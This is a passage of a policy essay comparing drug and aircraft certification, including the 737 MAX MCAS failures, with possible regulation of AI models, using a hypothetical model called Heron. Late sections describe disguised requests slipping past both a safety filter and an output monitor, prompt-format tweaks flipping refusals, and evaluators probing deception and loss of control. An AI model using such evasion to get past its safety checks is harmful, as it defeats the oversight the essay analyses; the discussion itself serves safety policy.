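In *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argue that delaying an AI model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because a model has so many uses. The same model might help doctors read scans, match patients to clinical trials and find weaknesses in computer systems. They wrote the piece after a White House adviser suggested approving AI models like drugs. In 2023, they had called AI licensing and similar proposals a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation."

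One reply is that people can keep using the previous model while they wait, so a delay deprives them only of the new model's improvements. The essay describes a 1988 protest outside the FDA, where more than 1,000 patients and activists demanded access to experimental AIDS treatments. Many AIDS patients had no good alternative, whereas most people who want a new AI model already have a fairly good one. This reply is weaker the faster models improve, and it won't satisfy someone who needs the newest model to defend a computer network. A regulator could give such people early access, which Thierer and Chilson themselves support for cybersecurity defenders.

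They also argue that requiring approval before release could violate the First Amendment because a model produces speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) replies that approval regulation could survive even if the First Amendment protects language models, because the approval process would give developers enough legal safeguards. The AI Now Institute treats the question as open. It notes that marketing a drug triggers FDA regulation, and that a rule controlling a product's sale may be safer in court than one controlling its marketing.

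The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted in July 2026 that a government with the power to approve models would use it to punish companies it dislikes, and that large companies would gain influence over the regulator. The FDA has faced the second problem. Stein and Dunlop report that about a quarter of its advisory committee members have had conflicts of interest, and that the consulting firm McKinsey advised the agency on opioids while working for companies that sold them. An AI regulator might depend on the industry even more, because so much of the expertise is there.

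However, the Cato Institute prefers the FDA's process to the informal one the White House was using, in which officials had backed supposedly voluntary tests with export controls. The FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, which gives companies due process and some predictability. The Cato Institute wants Congress to write a law that covers only significant risks and puts checks on the regulator. Its argument therefore counts against vague approval rules, but also against having no formal rules if officials will block models anyway.

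Carpenter and Ezell have doubts about nearly every condition on their list, but they say their analysis is not an "impossibility result". Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but didn't require approval before sale. Regulators gained the power to veto new drugs decades later, after advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulation could also start with registration and incident reports, and add a veto once regulators know what to measure. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that going slowly is risky because the worst AI harms may be very hard to recover from. Congress strengthened drug regulation only after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, and the first major AI disaster could be far larger.

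## How aircraft certification works and what its record shows

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), like the FDA, makes companies show that a product is safe before the public can use it. But the FAA lets a company's own employees approve much of the evidence, which the FDA does not.

### One airliner's route into service

A company that wants to build a new airliner applies to the FAA for a type certificate, which covers the design. The company and the FAA first agree on a certification basis, the list of rules the design has to meet. For a completely new aircraft, these are usually the rules in force on the day the company applied. The FAA can add special conditions for features that the rules don't cover, and it can grant exemptions.

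The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes this stage as a negotiation. The two sides set out difficult points in "issue papers", all of which must be closed before the FAA can grant the certificate.

The company then explains how it will show that the Petrel meets each rule, whether by calculation, laboratory test, simulator or flight. For example, engineers load the wings to one and a half times the greatest force they should meet in service. Company pilots make the first test flights. Once the FAA has seen enough evidence, its own pilots fly some tests, and another group of FAA specialists decides what training airline pilots will need. The process can easily take five years.

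A type certificate approves the design but not the factory. The company also needs a production certificate, which requires a quality system that can ensure every Petrel is built to the approved design. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. Once Petrels are in service, the company must report certain failures and defects. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect the aircraft, change it, or fly it differently. It can also ground the whole fleet.

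The company therefore runs most of the tests, as a drug maker does. The company can't take the Petrel to a more lenient American regulator. Public money pays the FAA's staff, but the company pays the engineers who check its work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA can ask for any design data, though it has to know what to ask for. It can stop the product at any stage, including after the company has sold it.

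### One failure in a billion hours

The safety assessment starts with a list of everything the aircraft's systems do. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working, or if it worked when it shouldn't. They then classify each failure by its effects, and the class determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
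|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | The crew may not cope, and a few people may die | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft crashes and many people die | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure, one in a billion per flight hour, comes from a rough calculation in the regulators' guidance. Historically, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided this rate equally among them. The target therefore applies to each such failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

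Nobody can test for a rate that low, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose a flight computer on the Petrel fails once in 100,000 hours. If the plane has two and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, which easily meets the target.

But suppose one failure in every 100 has a cause, such as a power fault, that disables both computers. The aircraft would then lose both about once in 10 million hours, 100 times as often as the rules allow. Engineers therefore give backup systems separate power and wiring, and sometimes different hardware and software. The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely.

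Software needs a different approach because it doesn't wear out, and two computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake. The usual standard, DO-178C, sets how thoroughly developers have to check their work. They have to meet 71 objectives if a software failure could be catastrophic, and 26 if its worst effect would be minor.

Suppose the Petrel's software should lower the nose when the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. The developers have to trace this requirement to the detailed design, the lines of code and the tests. They also have to explain or remove any code that doesn't come from a requirement. At the strictest level, the tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough to show this. All three conditions hold in one test, and a different condition fails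 alone in each of the other three.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial airliner crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under the DO-178 standards. This record is impressive but narrow, because tracing code to its requirements shows only that the software does what those requirements say. If a requirement makes the software rely on a single sensor, correct code will do so even when the sensor is wrong.

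### Company engineers who act for the regulator

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every drawing and test report for every aircraft, and US law lets it delegate this work to qualified private people. For decades it appointed individual engineers, many of them employed by manufacturers, who could approve their employer's data on the FAA's behalf. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which authorises whole companies to select and manage their own representatives.

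There is a good case for delegation, since a manufacturer's engineers know the design best and delegating lets the FAA concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous. Most other aviation authorities delegate too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety, as long as the regulator stays involved and oversees it properly.

About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's ODA, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new to the job. It had to supervise Boeing's representatives and also make the findings that the FAA had not delegated to them.

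Boeing's representatives couldn't speak freely to the FAA. Those who had a problem were supposed to try to solve it inside the company first. Boeing's guidelines allowed them to contact the FAA directly only to clarify a technical method, and they then had to give the ODA a summary of the conversation.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to Congress, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) published the results. Unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond, but FAA interviews with the representatives also led to a formal finding about undue pressure.

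### How MCAS got through certification

Boeing's 737 first received a type certificate in 1967. The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, was the 12th model derived from it. A company that modifies a certified aircraft has to show, with some exceptions, that the changes and any parts they affect meet the current rules, but it doesn't have to reassess the rest of the aircraft.

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

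The sensors were the same as on the previous model, and MCAS didn't affect them, so Boeing didn't have to reassess them. But their readings could now move the stabiliser, which made a faulty reading much more dangerous. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for modified aircraft, and it recommended changing the rule to cover parts that affect a change as well as parts the change affects.

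MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016, after test flights showed poor handling near a stall, managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. Boeing didn't update the safety assessment, because it considered high speed the critical case.

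According to Indonesia's accident report, which AirInsight quotes, Boeing classed an unintended MCAS movement as "Major" in normal flight. A higher rating would have required more rigorous analysis.

Boeing also used a "Hazardous" rating, with a limit of one in 10 million. But it assumed only a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant conditions, so the system itself only had to meet a rate of one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and wasn't meant for this kind of calculation.

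The ratings depended on pilots correcting the problem quickly. Boeing assumed that a pilot would notice an unwanted movement within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move just over one degree, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which failure is coming. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the figure and several contradicting it. In FAA studies, private pilots sometimes took minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction. If a pilot took ten seconds, MCAS would have time to move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees.

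### What the FAA didn't know

Boeing already had evidence that a pilot could respond more slowly. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found this information in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018. At least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew about it. The rules didn't require Boeing to share it with the FAA, and there is no evidence that anyone did.

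If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it could hardly have kept a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it. In 2015 one representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, but the design stayed the same. Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX later told the committee that when he approved the more powerful version of MCAS, he didn't know that it used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

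Boeing also had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so that requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million or more. At a meeting in 2013, employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and a representative who was supposed to act for the FAA agreed. The employees were concerned that calling it a "new function" might mean more certification work and training.

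In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the new version. Because the manual left MCAS out, most MAX pilots didn't know the system existed.

Boeing had described MCAS to various FAA staff, but only in fragments, and had spread the details across several documents. The FAA first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated that review to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood the system, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, and that their involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

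That seems likely, but it wouldn't have been enough for the FAA to take the work back. An FAA engineer with the same scattered documents might have approved MCAS too. The House committee also describes cases in which FAA managers, who weren't on Boeing's payroll, overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its language is harsher than the technical review's. But it draws on about 600,000 pages of records, and the two reports agree on most of the main facts about MCAS.

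### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a replacement sensor that gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening and told them to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely, but the captain didn't mention in the maintenance log that they had used the cut-off switches.

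A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with an unwanted stabiliser movement. The next month, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the design. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

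On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa. As in the earlier crash, a sensor had given false readings and triggered MCAS. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The worldwide grounding lasted about 20 months, according to Flightradar24.

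Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) writes that they concluded that Boeing set events in motion, but that the crash wouldn't have happened without the other factors. These included the missing log entry and the crew's trouble managing several alarms at once, according to the accident archive BAAA.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) argued that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, as Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports. The House committee points out that three of the four pilots in the two crashes had flown 737s for more than 4,000 hours. Better flying might have saved the aircraft, but Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that ordinary crews would respond correctly within seconds, and two crews in five months failed to do so.

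### Reform, and a panel without bolts

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people a company selects as its representatives, and those representatives may talk to FAA staff directly. The FAA can't delegate its findings on critical new design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

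These changes closely match what went wrong with MCAS, but they did less to fix problems in the factories. In June 2018, months before the first crash, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 plant in Renton, Washington, warned a manager that pressure to meet the schedule was harming quality. He later testified that he had suggested stopping production, as the military would, and that the manager replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation.

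On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The panel, called a door plug, filled an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened it so that others could repair rivets, and had then closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. They had made no record of the work, so no inspector knew to check it.

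The approved design was sound, so a perfect review for the type certificate couldn't have prevented the accident. The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 a month and spent six weeks auditing Boeing and its main supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. The New York Times reported that Boeing failed 33 of the 89 production checks. In 2025 the NTSB mainly blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers, but also criticised the FAA, whose routine surveillance hadn't made Boeing fix a repeated problem with undocumented removals.

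The door plug accident is evidence against weak outside checks as much as against self-assessment. The FAA was independent and had the power to stop production, but it didn't examine the factory thoroughly until an accident prompted it to.

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of this work to Boeing, and the two began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA argued that its inspectors could then spend more time watching the aircraft being built. This is reasonable if they do use the time that way, since an inspector who sees only a finished aircraft may not be able to tell that a hidden bolt is missing. In October 2025 the FAA raised the MAX production limit to 42 a month.

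### Learning from crashes and near misses

The NTSB is separate from the FAA and doesn't write aviation rules or certify aircraft, so it can criticise the FAA without having to defend its own earlier decisions. It can't order changes, but it publishes its recommendations and tracks whether the FAA adopts them.

Under an international agreement known as Annex 13, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. The purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to determine liability. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built or registered, or where its operator is based, can take part, and others can help. Australia, for example, appointed a representative to the Lion Air investigation, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

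Investigators can have national loyalties too. Ethiopia's government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and its investigators named MCAS, acting on false sensor readings, as the probable cause of the crash. The NTSB, from Boeing's home country, wanted the report to pay more attention to the crew. It also found that the sensor had probably failed because a bird hit it, and said the Ethiopian report left out the evidence for this. When Ethiopia published its report without the American comments, the NTSB (2022) put them on its own website. France's investigators also published separate comments, so outsiders could compare the arguments.

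Besides investigating accidents, the aviation industry tries to learn from near misses. It began doing so systematically after an avoidable crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

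In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it confidential reports about hazards and mistakes, including their own. NASA runs it because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licence. NASA staff remove names before sharing a report. If someone broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

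The system has collected more than two million reports. They help people discover problems but are a poor measure of how common those problems are, because reporting is voluntary. A useful report also depends on the crew recognising what matters. The pilots on the earlier Lion Air flight found the action that saved their aircraft, but they had never heard of MCAS, and the next crew didn't learn what they had done.

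### Why certification can't take all the credit

Flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that about one passenger died for every 350,000 who boarded a commercial flight worldwide from 1968 to 1977. From 2018 to 2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes, the risk was almost 40 times lower, at about one in 13.7 million.

In 2019, the chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review said airliners worldwide had recently had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and credited certification with a major role in that record. Certification probably helped because it made manufacturers look for dangerous failures before anyone had died from them, and because its updated rules applied lessons from old crashes to new designs.

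But many other things improved over the same decades. Jet engines became more reliable. Airlines trained crews in simulators and taught junior pilots to challenge their captains. New instruments warned pilots about nearby mountains and other aircraft, and weather forecasts got better. Regulators required some of these improvements, but often through rules for airlines and pilots rather than the certification of new designs. Manufacturers and airlines also had strong reasons to avoid crashes, which frighten customers and destroy expensive aircraft.

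Barnett and Torra found that in 2018–2022, the risk of death from flying was more than 30 times as high in the group of countries with the worst records as in the group with the best. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same Boeing and Airbus models, with the same type certificates, so most of the gap must come from differences in maintenance, training, airports, air traffic control and local regulators.

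Certification also does little to reduce some of the dangers that remain in countries with good safety records. In January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people in the first major US airline crash since 2009. Both aircraft were flying under air traffic control, in airspace where pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls for years.

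## Where the aviation analogy holds and where it fails for AI

Aircraft certification works well for software that people write, but not for software that learns its behaviour from data. DO-178C requires the developers of the Petrel, the hypothetical airliner from the previous section, to trace every line of code to a written requirement. Heron's developer could write a requirement too, such as refusing to help anyone make a virus. But Heron's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a training program adjusted. Researchers can sometimes find numbers that contribute to a refusal, but nobody can say what all the others are for.

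*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) quotes a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) report that calls the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning "statistical rather than deterministic". Inspectors of ordinary software can check each path a program might take, but *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) points out that this is infeasible for a neural network, which often has millions of unstructured intermediate steps.

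Zietsman suggests applying aviation's rules to the written instructions that govern an AI system, since those are documents too. The author of the instructions would have to state how to verify each one and which changes would make it out of date. The requirement about changes comes from aviation's rules for software tools, under which a company that moves an approved tool to a new setting has to show that the approval still applies. That would be sensible for AI safety tests as well. Neither requirement ensures that a model will follow its instructions, however clear they are. Zietsman is also promoting his own framework for grading such documents.

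### How aviation handles machine learning

In guidance from 2024, EASA tries to make up for the missing traceability with "learning assurance", which covers the training data and the training process as well as the finished model. The applicant declares an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system will operate, such as speeds and altitudes. The applicant then has to show that the data represent that range and that the model is reliable throughout it.

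According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps in a system's operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to operate in), and suggests dividing the domain into boxes to check the data and the model in each. If engineers split the range of each measurement into ten intervals, they have 1,000 boxes to check for a system that takes three measurements and 10^20 for one that takes 20.

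The 2024 guidance also limits the use of machine learning. EASA said it would initially accept no learned component whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the two worst classes. For unsupervised learning, where the training data don't include the right answers, it would accept only components whose failure would have minor effects. *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* (Hayes and Skogstad, 2025) adds that a system is not allowed to keep learning during a flight. Developers can use the flight data in a later version, but that version must be certified again.

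These rules are unfinished, but by 2023 EASA had applied its early guidance to some certification projects through special conditions. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In June 2026 it released draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning (roughly, learning by trial and error) and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects regulators to accept a new industry standard as a way to comply. That standard was still a draft in October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December, according to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026).

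Aviation has mostly kept machine learning out of functions where a failure could kill people. Aircraft makers can do this because they can build those functions with ordinary software. Heron's main component is a neural network, so a regulator with the same policy would have to restrict what people use Heron for or which other systems it can control.

### A neural network with an answer sheet

Engineers can do much better when they already know every right answer. ACAS X, a new collision avoidance system, tells pilots how to avoid a nearby aircraft by looking up the best manoeuvre in a table. The raw table takes hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. Neural networks can store nearly the same information in far less space, but they get some of the entries wrong.

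Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built two simplified systems of this kind, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. They trained and tested the networks on the same data, which was every entry in the tables. This was appropriate because the networks only had to memorise a known table, whereas most machine learning models are supposed to handle new cases. Whenever a network got an entry wrong, the researchers put the right answer in a separate correction table. The finished system checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

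The turning networks got 99.65% of about 2.2 million table entries right, which left roughly 7,500 corrections. The climbing networks got 97.77% of about 36 million right, which left roughly 800,000. With the corrections, both systems match their original tables at every entry and take up only about 5 and 223 megabytes, respectively. In this design, a system with a badly trained network would be just as accurate but would need a larger correction table.

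The guarantee covers only the points in the table. Real aircraft also fly between those points, so the system rounds to the nearest one. The turning system assumes both aircraft are moving at 200 feet per second. A version for the full range of conditions would need about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the table, compared with 54,000 here. EASA's 2024 limits would probably keep even that version off airliners for now, because a wrong instruction could cause a collision.

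Nobody could build the same thing for Heron. Even if users typed only 20-word prompts from a 10,000-word vocabulary, there would be 10^80 possible prompts, and no table gives the right answer to each. Heron's filter serves a purpose a bit like that of the correction table, but its choices of which answers to block are guesses. An AI service can often refuse a request or shut down without hurting anyone, which is an advantage over an aircraft.

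### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

A company would need about three billion hours without a failure to demonstrate aviation's strictest target with 95% confidence, according to the rule of three. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours. Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this kind of argument about software and concluded that testing alone couldn't establish such low failure rates.

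AI developers can at least build up test hours faster. A million copies of Heron could run for three billion hours in about four months, though that is a large part of a model's commercial life. The result would be informative only if the tests resembled real use and someone recognised every failure.

Suppose someone instead calculated Heron's failure rate from its design, as aircraft engineers do. Its filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and a second system, which monitors Heron's answers, also misses one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, one dangerous request in a million gets past both. But a disguise that gets a request past the filter may well get it past the monitor too. If the monitor misses one in ten of the dangerous requests that the filter misses, one in 10,000 gets past both, which is 100 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

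Aircraft designers give redundant systems separate power and wiring so that their failures are independent. AI developers have no equivalent way to keep the failures of two AI systems independent, especially if they trained both on similar data.

### Certifying AI by sampling

Levy and Perl propose a way to certify AI against a numerical target without knowing how the model works inside. A regulator would announce the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then run a statistical test, and the model would get a certificate only if the test's upper limit on its failure rate was no higher than the target.

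The example is a car's emergency braking system, which must recognise pedestrians. The tester takes a photo that the system classifies correctly and makes many altered copies, for example with glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after a mathematical adjustment, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The tester repeats this with many other photos, averages the results and adds a margin for error.

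The first stage is a good idea even if the second doesn't work. It would require someone to state publicly how much failure is acceptable, which Levy and Perl say no major AI framework currently does. Anyone with access to the model could also repeat the test after an update. But the example uses aviation's target of one in a billion, which is hard to support statistically.

On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion result lies about six standard deviations from the average. The tester would almost never see a score that far out, so the estimate depends on scores following the curve well beyond the data. Levy and Perl report that when the altered inputs contain random typing errors, language models' scores often fail the check for whether they follow a bell curve. In one such case, researchers could count every possibility, and they found a true score of 94.61% where the method had estimated 94.44%.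 That gap is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion.

The margin for error is an even bigger obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which says how many samples *n* are enough to keep the error in an average below *t*, except with probability *α*:

*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*t*²)

For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, the test would need about 2.3 × 10^18 photos, which would take about 73,000 years at a million photos a second. For a margin of one in 1,000, it would need only 2.3 million. The method could therefore be useful for fairly common failures that do limited damage, but not for the failures that worry people most about Heron.

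The test also starts from photos that the system gets right, so it doesn't count pedestrians the system misses in the original photos. It doesn't cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar situations either. Levy and Perl acknowledge many of these limits and list certifying a deployed system among their next steps.

### Bounded flights and open-ended conversations

An airliner has limits on its speed, altitude and weight, and its pilots know them. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking anyone who wants to use AI what the system should not be used for. Heron's developer could list those uses, but the list wouldn't stop a criminal from trying them. The boundaries are also hard to draw. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's format made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of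 the time. Aviation's approach should work better for a narrow product built on Heron, such as one that only summarises maintenance records.

Failure rates make sense for aircraft because parts wear out and birds hit sensors more or less at random. Hijackers choose flights deliberately, and aviation relies mainly on airport screening and locked cockpit doors to stop them. For AI, the nearest equivalents are checks on who can use a model and monitoring of what users do with it.

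Aircraft designs also change slowly. Hayes and Skogstad interviewed ten experts on aviation safety or AI, one of whom described manufacturers that spend five years researching and testing a component and then "don't want to touch it" unless something goes badly wrong. Hayes and Skogstad cite John Downer's argument that airliners became so reliable because their designs stayed stable through many hours of flying. If that is right, AI developers can't match that reliability by copying the certification process, because they replace models before anyone has comparable experience with them. One interviewee worried that new versions would arrive before regulators had time to assess how the last one performed in real life. Ten interviews can't show how widespread that worry is, but the underestimated changes to Boeing's 737 MAX are a reason to take it seriously.

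When an airliner crashes, the public usually hears within hours, and investigators can look for the flight recorders. If an AI model gives thousands of people slightly bad medical advice, perhaps nobody will notice. A developer's logs could record far more than a flight recorder does, but investigators may not be able to explain the model's behaviour from them. Some of the experts Hayes and Skogstad interviewed doubted that investigators could trace the cause of an AI failure.

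### Do AI buyers punish failures?

An airline that buys an unsafe aircraft risks its own crew and passengers. After a crash, its insurer pays and some of its customers may book with someone else. Manufacturers can lose sales too, since airlines don't want aircraft they can't fly. But airlines don't always push for more safety. Southwest's discount deal, for example, gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS.

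AI buyers could punish some failures faster than airlines can. If Heron leaked a bank's records, the bank might switch to another model within days, whereas an airline may wait years for new aircraft. It is unclear how often AI buyers leave over safety, and they have little reason to leave over harm to strangers. Insurers won't add much pressure if they succeed in excluding AI risks from their policies.

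The two industries also have different incentives to support standards. An opinion piece in Fortune (2020) argues that a lack of regulation can hold back innovation in aviation. An aircraft maker can't sell a learned system for a critical function until the regulator has a way to approve it, so it benefits from helping to write the rules. A chatbot developer can usually sell its product unless a law forbids it, so it may prefer to have no standard.

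### What AI could borrow

Independent accident investigation should transfer well to AI, because investigators don't have to predict a failure to learn from it. They would need a legal right to question the developer's staff and see its records, and the developer would have to keep those records. EASA's 2024 guidance already includes data recording for this purpose. Investigators might never find out why Heron gave a particular answer, but they could establish which tests the developer had run, what its staff knew and who approved the release. Much of the value of the 737 MAX investigations came from answering similar questions about Boeing.

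Protected reporting could help investigators find problems before anyone gets hurt. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) points out that people might not report hazards without a guarantee of anonymity. Anonymity would be harder to guarantee in AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and the details of an incident could reveal which team it came from. A public report on how someone got past Heron's filter could also help other people do it, so some reports might have to go only to developers. Preferably, the regulator wouldn't run the scheme, just as NASA rather than the FAA collects pilots' reports.

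Aviation authorities also accept much of each other's certification work, so manufacturers don't have to repeat every test in every country. For AI, a similar agreement would reduce the risk of theft, because fewer organisations would need access to a model. But one regulator's mistake can then spread to the others. Countries that had relied on the FAA's judgment of the 737 MAX had to decide for themselves whether to ground it. EASA's conference paper recommends that authorities develop common questions and terminology without all adopting one regulatory model. That looks like a realistic first step for AI too, since few countries have any certificates for frontier models that others could recognise.

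According to the same paper, an AI tool may not need its own approval if someone independently checks everything it produces, but it needs approval if people rely on its output unchecked. AI developers could apply this rule when they use one model to grade another's safety tests.

The main lesson of the 737 MAX is that a regulator can't safely delegate work it is unable to judge. The FAA could have stopped Boeing, but FAA engineers didn't understand MCAS well enough to see why they should. EASA suggests that authorities ask what expertise, documents and test evidence they need for proper oversight, and what they can review directly. An AI regulator would need people who can recognise a weak evaluation and run a better one. The size of Britain's AI Security Institute suggests this is possible, at least for a government willing to pay for it.

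### The case for supervised self-assessment

Aviation's record can also support leaving most of the safety assessment with developers, since outsiders may struggle to keep up with models that change every few months. Even after the 737 MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review accepted delegation under proper oversight. One expert Hayes and Skogstad interviewed thought that an aircraft designer who chooses a machine-learned component should have to work out whether it meets the safety requirements.

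For Heron, supervised self-assessment might mean that a regulator approves a few of the developer's employees to run the virus tests on the regulator's behalf. These employees could refuse to sign off on the results and could talk to the regulator without asking their managers. This would be much stricter than letting the chief executive decide, and the tests would be run by people who know the model well.

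Giving those employees the whole job would still be risky. Boeing's representatives had detailed rules, yet there is no evidence that any of them told the FAA about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS. Heron's representatives would have much vaguer standards, so more would depend on their judgment, and their employer would still pay their salaries. A cautious regulator could begin by delegating only the tests that its own staff can repeat.

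## What outside evaluations of frontier models have found so far

Outside evaluators already repeat some developers' safety tests and run their own, but they usually lack a regulator's power to demand access or refuse to approve a product. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

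### Who does the work

Most of the assessors are small and specialised. METR focuses on how much models can do on their own and whether people could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for deception, SecureBio tests biological knowledge, Irregular tests hacking skills, and Transluce emphasises white-box evaluations. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at between 21 and 50 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards.

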